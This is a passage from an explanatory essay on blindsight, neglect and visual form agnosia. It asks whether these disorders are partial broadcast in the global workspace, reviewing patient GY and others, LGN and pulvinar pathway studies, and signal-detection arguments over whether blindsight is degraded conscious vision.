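# Blindsight, visual form agnosia and neglect as possible cases of partial broadcast

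## The global workspace and what counts as broadcast

Blindsight, visual form agnosia and neglect are disorders of vision and attention that can follow brain injury. In each, patients may be unable to report something in front of their eyes even though information about it still influences what they do. Blindsight follows damage to primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field, called the blind field. People with visual form agnosia cannot tell shapes apart by looking, but may still open their fingers to the right width when they reach for an object. People with neglect overlook things on one side of space. Similarly, some people who no longer recognise faces still make guesses or show bodily responses that distinguish a familiar face from a stranger's.

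*Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) reports that a man with blindsight, known as GY, denied seeing targets in his blind field but still responded to them, and did so more accurately when a visible arrow had pointed to the right place. The philosopher Ned Block describes a typical blindsight test in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). An experimenter flashes a vertical line in the blind field and asks the patient what he saw. The patient answers "nothing", but when pressed to guess between vertical and horizontal, he says "vertical".

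Information about the line evidently got from the eye to the spoken guess, but it did not reach whatever process settles whether the patient saw anything. It may have entered the brain's general system for sharing information and reached only some of the processes that normally draw on that system. Or it may have travelled by a separate route and never entered the system. Choosing between these accounts makes sense only with some idea of what the sharing system is.

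### From specialised processes to broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He started by observing that the brain contains many specialised processes, such as recognising a face or keeping one's balance, which run in parallel and largely in isolation from one another. Isolation makes these processes fast, but a new kind of task may need several of them to combine their results. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed Baars's idea, say that the workspace overcomes this isolation by selecting one piece of information and making it available to the other processes.

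On Baars's model, as Dehaene (2026) summarises it in a lecture, only one coalition of processes sends its output to the workspace at any moment, so stimuli must compete for access. A stimulus can lose because it is too weak or because attention is elsewhere. People whose attention is occupied can miss an object shown for 700 milliseconds exactly where they are looking, although that is ample time to see it under ordinary conditions.

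Baars thought that the workspace lay mainly in a system running from the brainstem through the thalamus to the cortex. In 1998, Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues instead proposed a network of cortical neurons with long axons, which are especially dense in prefrontal and parietal cortex. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, explain how a content enters this network. A wave of activity first travels from the sensory areas through fast forward connections. If enough activity arrives to pass a threshold, slower feedback connections amplify it, and the resulting loop sustains itself and inhibits competing contents, a process called ignition. Otherwise the wave dies away. About 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, recordings of human brain activity diverge sharply between trials on which people see it and trials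 on which they miss it.

The clearest demonstration that Mashour and colleagues review is a study by van Vugt and colleagues (2018), who showed monkeys faint spots while recording from visual areas V1 and V4 and from prefrontal cortex. The monkeys reported seeing a spot by moving their eyes to it, and otherwise moved their eyes to a fixed place. Physically identical spots produced activity in V1 and V4 whether or not the monkey reported them, but only reported spots set off strong, lasting activity in prefrontal cortex. The weakest signals tended to fade between V1 and V4, and somewhat stronger ones between V4 and the frontal lobe. When a monkey reported a spot that was not there, prefrontal cortex had ignited without a stimulus.

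These results connect the theory with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a subject tells a signal from noise) from criterion (how much evidence the subject needs before saying yes). Sensitivity in the monkeys depended on how efficiently the signal travelled forward, and the criterion corresponded to the threshold for ignition. A "no" can therefore come from a poor signal or a high threshold, and the same is true when a patient reports seeing nothing.

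The monkey evidence is hard to interpret because the experimenters had trained the animals to respond differently to seen and missed spots, so some of the frontal activity may reflect the decision or the eye movement. Mashour and colleagues cite other recordings that weaken this objection, in which prefrontal neurons followed the content of perception in monkeys that merely watched. But a late brain wave called the P3b, which proponents had treated as the most consistent sign of ignition in humans, disappears when a stimulus is irrelevant to the task, even though people report having seen it. Researchers still dispute whether people had fully taken in such a stimulus or merely could have.

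Ignition lets a content outlast its stimulus and lets long-distance connections carry it to many parts of the brain. This distribution is the broadcast. A consumer is any process that takes in the content and acts on it, such as speech, memory, planning or the control of grip. Sanchez and colleagues (2019), whose work Mashour and colleagues also review, found signs of this distribution in humans when they could tell from activity in visual areas whether a person had detected a sound.

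The theory's proponents use different wordings for how far a content must spread to count as broadcast. Dehaene's lecture describes the workspace as broadcasting to "all other processors", while Mashour and colleagues write of "many local processors". Taken literally, the first wording makes partial broadcast a contradiction, while the second allows it. Dehaene and Naccache's phrase "all receiving processors" arguably allows it too, since a processor that has lost its incoming connections no longer receives. None of them gives a minimum number of processors.

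A patient may also have information available without acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) distinguishes actual access to a state from accessibility, and philosophers usually define access consciousness by accessibility. To show that a broadcast did not reach a consumer, an experimenter has to set a task that requires that consumer to use the content and then find that it cannot.

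### Unreported for want of strength, attention or connection

Dehaene and colleagues classified the ways information can go unreported. In subliminal processing, the stimulus is too weak or too brief to cause ignition. The brain can still process it as far as the meaning of a word, and it can produce priming, an effect on the response to the next stimulus. In preconscious processing, the stimulus is strong enough but attention is occupied, so the information stays in a sensory store for a few hundred milliseconds. If attention turns to it in time, the person sees the stimulus.

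An experiment on the attentional blink shows how strong a preconscious signal can be. In the attentional blink, attending to one item makes people miss another that appears soon after it. For about 180 milliseconds, the brain's electrical response to a missed word was almost indistinguishable from its response to a seen word, yet participants gave the missed word the same visibility rating as when there was no word.

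Neither category fits information that remains inaccessible to consciousness however strong the stimulus is and however hard the person attends. Dehaene and colleagues added a category for this, the functionally disconnected system, in which neurons encode the information explicitly but lack the two-way connections with parietal and prefrontal cortex that ignition needs. The circuits that control breathing are an ordinary example. Damage to white matter, the fibres that connect distant brain regions, can produce the same disconnection in a patient whose brain still extracts an object's colour or a word's identity.

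It is not obvious where the patients belong in this scheme. Dehaene and colleagues discuss GY under subliminal processing. They also note that stimuli that a patient with neglect fails to see can activate visual cortex strongly, which looks closer to the preconscious case. Disconnection was still partly hypothetical in 2006, since they ask in the same article whether anyone can identify model cases of it. The scheme has no place for a content that ignites the workspace but reaches only half of the systems that usually use it. Dehaene and colleagues thought their categories might cover all the known conditions, so partial broadcast is an addition to their theory.

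### Telling partial broadcast from a separate route

Partial broadcast is the hypothesis that the workspace receives a content and distributes it, but it reaches only some of its usual consumers. The rival hypothesis is that the processing happens outside the workspace, with a dedicated route carrying the content to its consumers and the workspace never receiving it.

Block sketches the second arrangement using a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter. In this model, a specialised module registers that the line is vertical. Injury has cut the module's path to the system that feeds reasoning and report, but its direct connection to the response systems survives. Through that connection, the module can influence a choice between two answers. Block calls the sketch highly speculative.

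Dehaene and Naccache's 2001 statement of the workspace theory began from the observation that a considerable amount of processing is possible without consciousness, while some tasks require it (quoted in Closer To Truth's *Baars's and Dehaene's Global Workspace Theory*). The two hypotheses differ over which tasks a patient should be able to do with information he cannot report.

| Test | Partial broadcast predicts | Processing outside the workspace predicts |
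|---|---|---|
| A new use for the information | Success wherever a connected consumer can do the task | Success only in responses that the dedicated route feeds |
| A delay before the response | The patient can hold the information at will | The information fades, unless the route has a store of its own |
| A demanding second task | Interference, because the workspace has limited capacity | Little interference |
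| Changing a plan because of the information | Possible | The information can only feed a plan already in place |
| Brain activity | Late, sustained and widespread | Confined to the route and its targets |

Several of these tests are weaker evidence of broadcast than they appear. A subject who consciously adopts an instruction such as "press left for small numbers" will also apply it to numbers shown too briefly to see, and the instruction shapes the resulting activity in motor cortex. So a patient's ability to apply an arbitrary rule to unseen information does not show that the information entered the workspace. Use of information after a delay is not decisive either, because Mashour and colleagues cite subliminal activity that lasted more than a second and sometimes several.

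A change of plan is better evidence. In a study that Dehaene and colleagues describe, Kunde and colleagues found that people tightened their control over responses after a conflict they had seen, but not after an unseen one. Once tightened, this control extended to unseen conflicts too. The exclusion task is related, because the subject has to use a piece of information to avoid the response it would automatically prompt.

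Both hypotheses also have to explain why the patient who says "nothing" says "vertical" a moment later. Both answers are spoken, so the explanation can't simply be that the content fails to reach speech. Defenders of partial broadcast have to say which consumer is missing, perhaps the one that judges whether there was something to see. If there is a separate route instead, its defenders have to explain how a visual module can influence the choice between two spoken words. Block writes that it does so "somehow", which leaves most of the process unexplained.

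All of this concerns what Block calls access consciousness. A content is access-conscious if it is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. Phenomenal consciousness is what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Block argues that either can occur without the other, at least in principle. Someone deep in conversation may hear a drill outside for some time before noticing it, which he takes to be experience without access. To illustrate access without experience, he imagines a "superblindsight" patient who prompts himself to guess and finds himself knowing what is in his blind field, without any visual experience of it. He knew of no such patient. He also decided not to count ordinary blindsight guesses as access, and acknowledged that access comes in degrees and that his choice suited his argument. Dehaene and Naccache reject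 the separation, holding that global availability is what we experience as a conscious state. One can ask which consumers a content reaches without settling that dispute.

### What a dissociation shows

The evidence from patients consists mostly of dissociations, in which a patient fails at one task but succeeds at another that seems to need the same information. *Visual consciousness explained by its impairments*, a 2015 review in *Current Opinion in Neurology*, describes how researchers usually draw a principle from such a case and then check whether it holds in healthy people.

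A single dissociation may occur only because the failed task is harder, and this explanation is often difficult to rule out. An injury might leave a faint, noisy signal that is enough for choosing between two answers but not for a confident report, even if one process handles both tasks. This is a real possibility in blindsight. Block discusses the psychologist Martha Farah's observation that perception without awareness always turns out to be worse than normal perception.

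A double dissociation answers the objection by adding a patient with the opposite pattern. If one person can grasp an object but not describe its shape, and another can describe it but not grasp it, neither task can simply be the harder one, so the two abilities must depend on at least partly different processes. But a double dissociation does not show where those processes separate. Two outgoing connections from a shared workspace could fail separately, and so could two routes that never meet, so choosing between the hypotheses requires the more specific tests in the table.

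### The theory after the Cogitate test

The Cogitate Consortium, which brought together proponents of rival theories and neutral researchers, has published the most demanding test of the workspace theory so far. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) tested it against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a network acts on itself and places it mainly in the back of the cortex. All sides agreed beforehand on what would count as failure. The consortium then showed clearly visible faces, objects and letter-like shapes to 256 people while recording their brain activity by three methods.

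Workspace theory had some success, since prefrontal activity indicated whether a person was looking at a face or an object. Accuracy was roughly 70 per cent from prefrontal electrodes, though, compared with more than 95 per cent from those at the back of the brain, and the direction a face was turned generally could not be decoded from prefrontal cortex. The theory also predicted a second ignition when the picture vanished, because the workspace would have to update its content, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of responses at onset and offset. The planned measure of long-distance synchrony failed to support the theory, but a different measure found the expected links between prefrontal and visual areas. Integrated information theory also missed central predictions.

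According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, poor sensitivity cannot explain the missing second ignition, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared. The consortium declared no winner, and workspace proponents have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further test in monkeys and mice.

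The results count more against the proposed anatomy and timing than against the idea of a shared workspace, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could change the former and keep the latter. The experiment also did not compare seen with unseen stimuli, the comparison that matters most for these patients. However, the participants presumably saw which way each face was turned, though their task never required them to use this information, and their prefrontal cortex showed little sign of it. The lack of a prefrontal signal in a patient's brain scan would therefore be weak evidence that the information had stayed outside the workspace.

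## What blindsight patients can do and the pathways that carry it

In normal vision, most signals travel from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, and from there to primary visual cortex, or V1. V1 sends its output to the surrounding visual areas, which send signals on to the parietal and temporal lobes. The V1 in each hemisphere handles the opposite side of the scene. A stroke or injury that destroys the left V1 therefore leaves a person blind to everything on the right, whichever eye they use, and partial damage leaves a smaller blind patch. The eyes still work and keep sending signals to the brain.

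Some of those signals never went to V1. The retina has ten separate targets in the primate brain, as the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz explains in *Blindsight revisited* (1996). The pathways that bypass V1 are small compared with the main one, but they contain five times as many fibres as the auditory nerve. He was not surprised that monkeys without V1 can learn visual tasks. One such monkey, Helen, still reached for things and blinked at them after damage to her visual cortex on both sides, according to *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness*. But people with similar damage said they were blind, and that needed explaining.

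### Guesses about unseen targets

Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost reported the first human experiment of this kind in 1973. Their patients insisted they saw nothing in the blind field, so the experimenters asked them to guess where a light had appeared and to look there. The patients' eyes moved towards it (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022, *The nature of blindsight*). *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* (Werth, 2022) describes a later version in which a light came on for a tenth of a second at one of five positions while a sound marked the moment. The light was gone before the patient's eyes began to move, so he could not have found it by searching, yet where he looked correlated clearly with where it had been.

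In 1974, Weiskrantz and his colleagues published experiments with a patient known as DB. Surgeons had removed V1 from DB's right hemisphere, and he reported seeing nothing on his left. Overgaard and Mogensen (2014) summarise the results in *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*. When DB was asked to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, the match between eye position and target was weak. When he reached with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. Testing only his eye movements would therefore have badly underestimated how much his brain had registered. He could also tell an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one well above chance, and he did better with larger figures.

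Some patients can guess almost perfectly whether a light has appeared in their blind field. Werth describes a man known as HU, who was tested with a light that appeared on half the trials. His guesses were right on 99 per cent of 290 trials, though he maintained that he never saw the light. In a second experiment, the light appeared either at the same position or at one where earlier tests had found no processing. HU was to say "no" if he was convinced that he could not detect it and "weak" if he had even the faintest idea that he could. His answers matched the light's position on only 61 per cent of 300 trials, where chance was 50 per cent, so he had very little insight into his ability to detect it.

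Researchers have tested GY more thoroughly than any other patient. A road accident when he was eight destroyed almost all of V1 in his left hemisphere, except for a small part that serves the centre of gaze. Weiskrantz and colleagues gave him four keys. He used two to say which way a spot in his blind field had moved, guessing if necessary, and the other two to say whether he had experienced it at all. When they lowered the contrast of a fast-moving spot, GY reported an experience on far fewer trials, but his answers about direction stayed accurate. When the spot moved at less than about 15 degrees of visual angle per second, he reported no experience but still judged its direction well. He could also copy the path of a moving target with his hand anywhere in his blind field, and could name colours there without any experience of colour.

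These abilities depend on small details of the test. GY performed at chance when he tried to detect a patch of light that brightened and faded gradually, under conditions that suit normal vision, but he was almost perfect when the change was slightly more abrupt. This sensitivity makes it hard to say how common blindsight is. Weiskrantz thought that only a minority of patients with V1 damage show it, but he also noted that injuries vary and usually spread beyond V1, and that few patients will sit through long sessions of guessing about things they can't see.

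### Walking, reflexes and faces

Most of these experiments require the patient to guess, but a patient known as TN did something closer to ordinary behaviour. Two strokes had destroyed V1 on both sides of his brain and left him clinically blind, yet he walked down a corridor and avoided the obstacles in it. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of such cases, treats this kind of obstacle avoidance as more telling than a correct guess because nobody forces the patient to choose.

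TN had already started walking, however, and the obstacles only changed his course. Changing course is less than deciding to do something because of what is in front of him. In an interview quoted by Ian Phillips (2021) in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, GY recalls that as a boy he "used to walk into lamp-posts". The two men's experiences are hard to compare, since TN had no sighted field to rely on and knew that researchers were watching him walk.

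Some responses need neither a guess nor a deliberate movement. Weiskrantz reports that lights in the blind field can change the electrical conductance of a patient's skin, and that the pupil responds to the pattern and colour of an unseen stimulus even when the amount of light stays the same. An unseen flash can also slow a patient's key press in response to a visible flash that follows it.

Affective blindsight is sensitivity to the emotional meaning of unseen stimuli, usually faces. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues found in 1999 that GY could tell emotional expressions apart when the faces appeared in his blind field. This result alone shows only that information about the expression also influenced his prompted guesses. Brain scans provide better evidence of an emotional response. John Morris and colleagues (2001) found that GY's amygdala, a structure involved in fear, responded to fearful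 faces that he did not report seeing.

### Type 1 and type 2

In type 1 blindsight, a patient discriminates stimuli without reporting any experience of them. In type 2, the patient reports a feeling that something was there but denies that the feeling was visual. Fast movement and abrupt onsets tend to produce type 2. During one brain scan, GY correctly judged the direction of a moving bar and said that he neither saw nor sensed it but "knew" that it had moved and which way. When the movement was slower or fainter, he reported no experience of it. The type of blindsight therefore depends on the test conditions as much as on the patient.

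Type 2 also differs from the Riddoch phenomenon, in which a person with damage to visual cortex consciously sees moving things but not still ones. Werth warns that some researchers have called this type 2 as well. The confusion matters because a patient who actually sees movement is no evidence for vision without awareness. (Phillips goes further and argues that even type 1 is weak conscious vision that patients don't acknowledge.)

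Hadid and Lepore (2017), in *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception*, explain the distinction in terms of the global workspace. They suggest that in type 1, visual and attentional networks process the stimulus locally, without the long-range activity that would make it globally available. In type 2, on their account, some long-range connections become active and produce a sense of awareness, but not enough to make the stimulus globally available. This account of type 2 is close to partial broadcast, but it is only a proposal, and nobody has measured these connections at work in the two conditions. Type 2 awareness could equally be vague because the signal is crude.

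Garric and colleagues describe the reverse pattern, which they call blindsense. They gave patients a scale that included "I felt something" as well as "I saw something". About half the patients gave ratings that distinguished trials with a stimulus from trials without one, yet performed at chance when forced to choose. If this finding holds up, type 1 blindsight and blindsense form a double dissociation between judging that something is there and choosing the right answer about it. The result is odd, though, because someone whose ratings track the presence of a stimulus is in effect detecting it, and should be able to use that information in a forced choice. Derrien and colleagues acknowledge that blindsense remains disputed.

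### Routes around primary visual cortex

Before looking for another pathway, researchers had to rule out that patients were still using V1, because light might scatter from the blind field into the sighted one. The standard control uses the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina and where everyone is blind. If a patient detects a light in the blind field around the disc but not a light on the disc, scattered light can't be the explanation, because it would have made both detectable.

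Blindsight may also depend on surviving islands of V1. Fendrich and colleagues found a patient whose blindsight was confined to a patch one degree wide, and Gazzaniga, who worked with them, argued that blindsight requires some intact V1. This may be right for that patient, but it fits GY badly, since he can follow movement throughout his blind field and neither brain scans nor fine-grained testing showed any islands. It also can't explain residual vision in monkeys after surgeons have completely removed V1.

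Two routes are the main candidates for carrying the information. One runs from the LGN straight to visual areas beyond V1, particularly the middle temporal area (MT, also called V5), which specialises in motion. Most LGN cells die after V1 damage because they have lost their target, but some of the small cells between the LGN's main layers survive and project directly to MT. The other route starts at the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to direct the eyes, and continues through the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus, to MT and the parietal lobe.

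In *Blindsight depends on the lateral geniculate nucleus* (2010), Schmid, Mrowka and colleagues removed part of V1 from one hemisphere in each of two macaques and trained the animals to look at small targets. In the blind patch, the monkeys found roughly half the targets at full contrast, but at low contrast they kept looking at the centre of the screen. A rotating checkerboard in the same patch activated V2, V3, V4, MT and the parietal area LIP, at about 20 per cent of normal strength on average. The researchers then injected a drug that temporarily silenced the part of the LGN serving the blind patch. Activity fell to less than 5 per cent of normal and the monkeys stopped detecting targets there, though they still found those on the other side of the visual field.

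The response in LIP matters for the workspace theory because signals can evidently reach the parietal lobe without V1, and the theory gives parietal cortex a large part in broadcasting. But the response was a faint one in one area that helps control eye movements, and it fell well short of the strong, self-sustaining activity that the theory requires for ignition.

Ajina and Bridge (2018), in *Blindsight relies on a functional connection between hMT+ and the lateral geniculate nucleus*, looked for the same route in people. They showed moving dots to 14 patients with V1 damage on one side and asked in which of two intervals the dots had moved. Eight patients could do this in the blind field and six could not. In those eight, the human counterpart of MT responded to the dots, and more strongly to faster ones, much as it does in healthy people. Its activity also correlated with activity in the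 LGN, at 0.25 on average, compared with about zero in the other six patients. The links from MT to the pulvinar and to the superior colliculus did not differ between the groups.

This study's strength is its comparison of patients with and without blindsight, because whatever explains blindsight should be missing in patients who lack it. But correlated activity doesn't prove that one area drives the other, and across all 14 patients the strength of the LGN link did not reliably predict performance. The choice of test may also have determined the result. Hadid and Lepore objected to an earlier study of the same route's anatomy because patients who fail a motion test might still have looked towards a brief flash, an ability that might depend on the colliculus. The objection applies here too, since Ajina and Bridge also used motion to sort their patients.

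Hadid and Lepore report that blindsight and collicular activity both disappear when experimenters use blue stimuli. This is evidence for the colliculus's role in blindsight, because the colliculus receives no input from the retinal cones that respond to short wavelengths. In *Dissecting the circuit for blindsight to reveal the critical role of pulvinar and superior colliculus*, Kinoshita, Kato and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence from two macaques that had lost all or most of V1 on one side years before and had learned to look accurately at high-contrast targets in the affected field. When the experimenters injected a drug into the pulvinar, the monkeys missed many more targets and took longer to reach the ones they hit.

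Some of the drug might have leaked into the nearby LGN, as Kinoshita and colleagues admit. Their other experiment avoids this problem. They injected one virus into the pulvinar and another into the colliculus, so that only cells running from the colliculus to the pulvinar picked up both. Giving the monkeys an antibiotic then stopped those cells from transmitting. After about ten days, eye movements became slower and less accurate, though only to some positions. The effect was moderate, but it is hard to explain unless this pathway helped guide the eye movements.

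If silencing the LGN abolishes blindsight, it is surprising that blocking a different route also impairs it. Kinoshita and colleagues suggest that differences in lesion size and task explain this. Their monkeys had much larger lesions than those of Schmid and colleagues, and only 18 to 34 per cent of the small cells thought to project to MT remained in the LGN on the damaged side. After such damage, the brain may rely more on the pulvinar. The routes also partly overlap. The colliculus sends fibres to the surviving layers of the LGN, so silencing the LGN may have cut off part of the colliculus's contribution too.

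Danckert and Rossetti tried to match each blindsight ability to a pathway. In their scheme, which Derrien and colleagues review, pointing and eye movements depend on the colliculus and the parietal lobe, attention to unseen stimuli depends on MT, and forced guesses depend on projections from the LGN to the ventral stream, the pathway towards the temporal lobe. If blindsight happens outside the workspace, we would expect each kind of response to have its own pathway. However, the scheme doesn't neatly fit the experiment by Schmid and colleagues, in which monkeys' eye movements depended on the LGN.

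### Responses the information does not reach

Together, these routes support eye movements, pointing, prompted guesses and some emotional responses. Overgaard and Mogensen note that people with blindsight generally need cues and prompts before they respond to anything in the blind field, and that they behave as if blind there in everyday life and in standard clinical tests. TN's walk and Helen's reaching are the main exceptions.

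The information also fails to reach ordinary report, even when the report doesn't require speech. Cowey and Stoerig trained monkeys that had lost V1 on one side to press a special panel whenever no light appeared in their sighted field. The monkeys could locate lights in the blind field very well. But when such a light appeared during this new task, they pressed the panel for "no light" because they did not judge that anything had appeared.

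Persaud and Cowey (2008), in *Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision*, used another method, an exclusion task, to show the limits of what GY could do with unseen information. The task does not depend on asking whether he saw anything. A striped pattern appeared in either the upper or the lower part of his vision, and he had to name the opposite location, answering "lower" if the pattern was in the upper part.

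GY followed the instruction in his sighted field, but in his blind field he tended to name the place where the pattern actually was. He made more mistakes as the contrast of the pattern increased. Derrien and colleagues summarise the result as performance at chance, which leaves out the most important finding, that he did worse than chance. Someone with no information about the pattern would be right half the time, and someone with faint but usable information would be right more often, improving as the pattern became stronger. GY's below-chance performance therefore shows that information about the pattern was affecting his answers, but he was unable to use it to name the other place.

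To obey the instruction, he had to use the pattern's location to work out a different answer. In the blind field, the location seems instead to have prompted the matching answer directly. He understood the rule and could apply it in his sighted field, so he lacked control only over this particular information. He could in principle have got round this by silently guessing where the pattern was and then saying the opposite. Either this did not occur to him or it did not work, perhaps because the unseen pattern influences whichever answer he is about to give, including a reversed one.

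This is some of the better evidence that blindsight lacks the flexibility of normal seeing, though it comes from a single patient who was injured as a child, when the brain reorganises more easily. It also counts against the idea that GY's information enters the workspace but fails to reach the judgement of whether he saw something. If the information failed to reach only that judgement, he should have been able to use the pattern's location to plan without feeling that he had seen it.

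### Attention in the blind field

The visible arrow helped GY respond to unseen targets, which shows that he can attend to a place where he sees nothing. Overgaard and Mogensen report that Robert Kentridge and colleagues found that unseen cues in GY's blind field could also guide his attention, even to places in his sighted field. Spatial attention is therefore one of the consumers that unseen information can reach.

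The finding also means that GY's case is not preconscious in the classification of Dehaene and colleagues. GY can attend to the correct part of his blind field, and respond better as a result, but still report nothing, so a lack of attention can't be what keeps the stimulus from awareness. The cause might be a weak signal or damage to the connections that would carry the signal into the workspace.

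The cueing result is harder to reconcile with the exclusion task. An unseen cue that only drew attention to its own position could not send attention to the other side of the visual field, so GY must have been using what he knew about where the cue pointed. That looks like the kind of flexibility he lacked when he had to name the opposite location. He may have consciously adopted a rule for the cues before the trial began, which the unseen cue merely triggered, as happens when healthy people apply a prepared instruction to numbers they cannot see. But he had also adopted a rule in the exclusion task. Perhaps the pull towards naming the true location was too strong for a prepared rule to overcome, while no comparable pull opposed a shift of attention.

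## Whether blindsight is unconscious or weak conscious vision

Experiments on blindsight compare two kinds of answer from the same patient, who denies seeing anything and then guesses well. Campion, Latto and Smith objected in 1983 that this comparison is unfair, because someone who sees faintly and says "yes" only when quite sure will also deny seeing and guess well. Phillips has revived the objection and argues that blindsight is very poor and unusual conscious vision. Signal detection theory lets us calculate how much of the difference between the two kinds of answer caution alone could explain.

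### How a cautious criterion imitates blindness

In this theory, every trial, even a blank one, produces some internal evidence that a stimulus was there, because the nervous system is noisy. The evidence on blank trials follows a bell curve, and adding a stimulus shifts the curve towards higher values. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The subject says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds his criterion.

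Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but an experimenter can count hits ("yes" when there was a stimulus) and false alarms ("yes" when there was none). The function $z$ turns each proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 2 per cent becomes roughly −2. Then:

$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

$$c = -\frac{z(\text{hits}) + z(\text{false alarms})}{2}$$

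The criterion $c$ is zero for an unbiased subject and positive for a cautious one.

Two-alternative forced choice works differently. The stimulus appears in one of two places, or at one of two moments, and the subject says which. He only has to pick the alternative with more evidence, so it doesn't matter how much evidence he would demand before saying "yes". The difference between the two amounts of evidence averages $d'$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, because both amounts vary. He is right whenever the difference favours the correct alternative, which gives:

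$$\text{proportion correct} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose a subject has a $d'$ of 1 and a $c$ of 2.5. His criterion is three standard deviations above the average blank trial and two above the average stimulus trial, so he says "seen" on about 2 per cent of stimulus trials and almost never on blank ones. If half the trials contain a stimulus, his yes/no answers are right 51 per cent of the time, which looks like blindness. In forced choice he is right 76 per cent of the time. The same signal produces both results, so a gap between the two percentages is no evidence of a second, unconscious signal. To find one, an experimenter has to compare $d'$ in the two tests.

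Lloyd, Abrahamyan and Harris (2013), in *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight*, showed how easily the percentages can mislead. They disrupted healthy volunteers' vision with a magnetic pulse to the back of the head, a tenth of a second after a faint tilted bar appeared. Earlier studies using similar pulses had reported that people could respond correctly to things they denied seeing. Lloyd and colleagues found the same pattern in three experiments when they compared percentages, but it disappeared each time they compared $d'$.

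The better a patient guesses, though, the more caution this explanation requires. HU, who guessed correctly on 99 per cent of trials whether a light had appeared, must have had a $d'$ of about 4.7 if his guesses were unbiased. To say "seen" on fewer than 1 per cent of the trials with a light, he would have needed a criterion about seven standard deviations above the average blank trial. Such a criterion is mathematically possible, but it is hard to regard as ordinary caution.

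### GY's sensitivity in two kinds of test

Azzopardi and Cowey compared GY's performance in yes/no and forced-choice tests in 1997 and 1998. He was cautious about saying "yes". In one yes/no test his criterion $c$ was 1.867, while in forced choice he was essentially unbiased. With a $d'$ of 1, that criterion would lead him to say "yes" on only about 9 per cent of stimulus trials. For moving stimuli, caution seemed to explain the whole difference in performance, because his sensitivity was the same in both tests after the $\sqrt{2}$ correction.

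For stationary stimuli, GY's sensitivity in forced choice was higher than predicted from his yes/no answers, although the two matched in his sighted field and in healthy people. Brogaard and Gatzia's *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception* describes the 1998 version of the experiment, in which he looked for black and white stripes at four levels of contrast and the discrepancy appeared at all four. Yoshida and Isa later found a similar discrepancy in monkeys without V1.

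A criterion shift alone cannot explain why GY's sensitivity ($d'$) was higher in forced-choice tests than in yes/no tests, because raising the criterion reduces both hits and false alarms and leaves $d'$ unchanged. Many researchers therefore concluded that his forced choices relied on a signal that he could not use for his yes/no answers.

Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested another possibility in 2001. GY's criterion might wander from trial to trial. If it varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the yes/no test will underestimate his sensitivity:

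$$d'_{\text{measured}} = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}$$

A criterion that varies as much as the evidence does would make a true $d'$ of 1 look like 0.71. Forced-choice performance would not be affected, because it doesn't depend on the criterion. There was also some evidence for this idea, because GY's answer on one trial influenced his answer on the next, as would happen if his criterion were poorly stabilised.

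Phillips notes that a review by Yeshurun and colleagues found little reason to accept the $\sqrt{2}$ rule in general. But the rule did hold for GY's sighted field and for moving stimuli in his blind field, so a general failure of the rule is a poor explanation of why stationary stimuli were different.

### Phillips's argument

Phillips's case has five premises:

1. One weak signal, together with a very cautious criterion, can produce both the denials and the good guesses.
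2. GY's criterion in his blind field really is very cautious, and where his sensitivity seems to differ between tests, a wandering criterion can account for it.
3. If the signal is conscious, patients should sometimes acknowledge it when experimenters change the question or the available answers, and they do.
4. If the same signal lies behind guesses and reports, then reports of awareness should become more common as accuracy improves, and on the whole they do.
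5. A second, unconscious signal is an extra assumption, and we should make it only if the simpler account fails.

He concludes that the simpler account has not failed, and that blindsight is therefore best understood as degraded conscious vision.

Two experiments with GY support the third premise. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright light at many points in his blind field. When they told him to press a key if he *saw* something, he hardly responded except near the centre of gaze and along the vertical midline. When they told him to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the supposedly blind area. In an experiment by Kentridge and colleagues, GY knew in advance where a black disc might flash. At two of the positions he was right on 97 and 98 per cent of trials, reported awareness on more than 60 per cent, and said he was "seeing a lot".

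For the fourth premise, Phillips relies partly on an experiment in which Zeki and ffytche asked GY about the direction of movement. In most blocks of 50 trials, he either reported no awareness and performed at chance, or reported awareness and performed better. In fewer blocks, he reported no awareness but still did better than chance. Azzopardi and Cowey thought he might have got bored and stopped reporting. The correlation between awareness and accuracy is weaker support than Phillips suggests. A stronger stimulus would strengthen an unconscious signal as well as a conscious one, so awareness and accuracy could rise together even if they depended on different signals.

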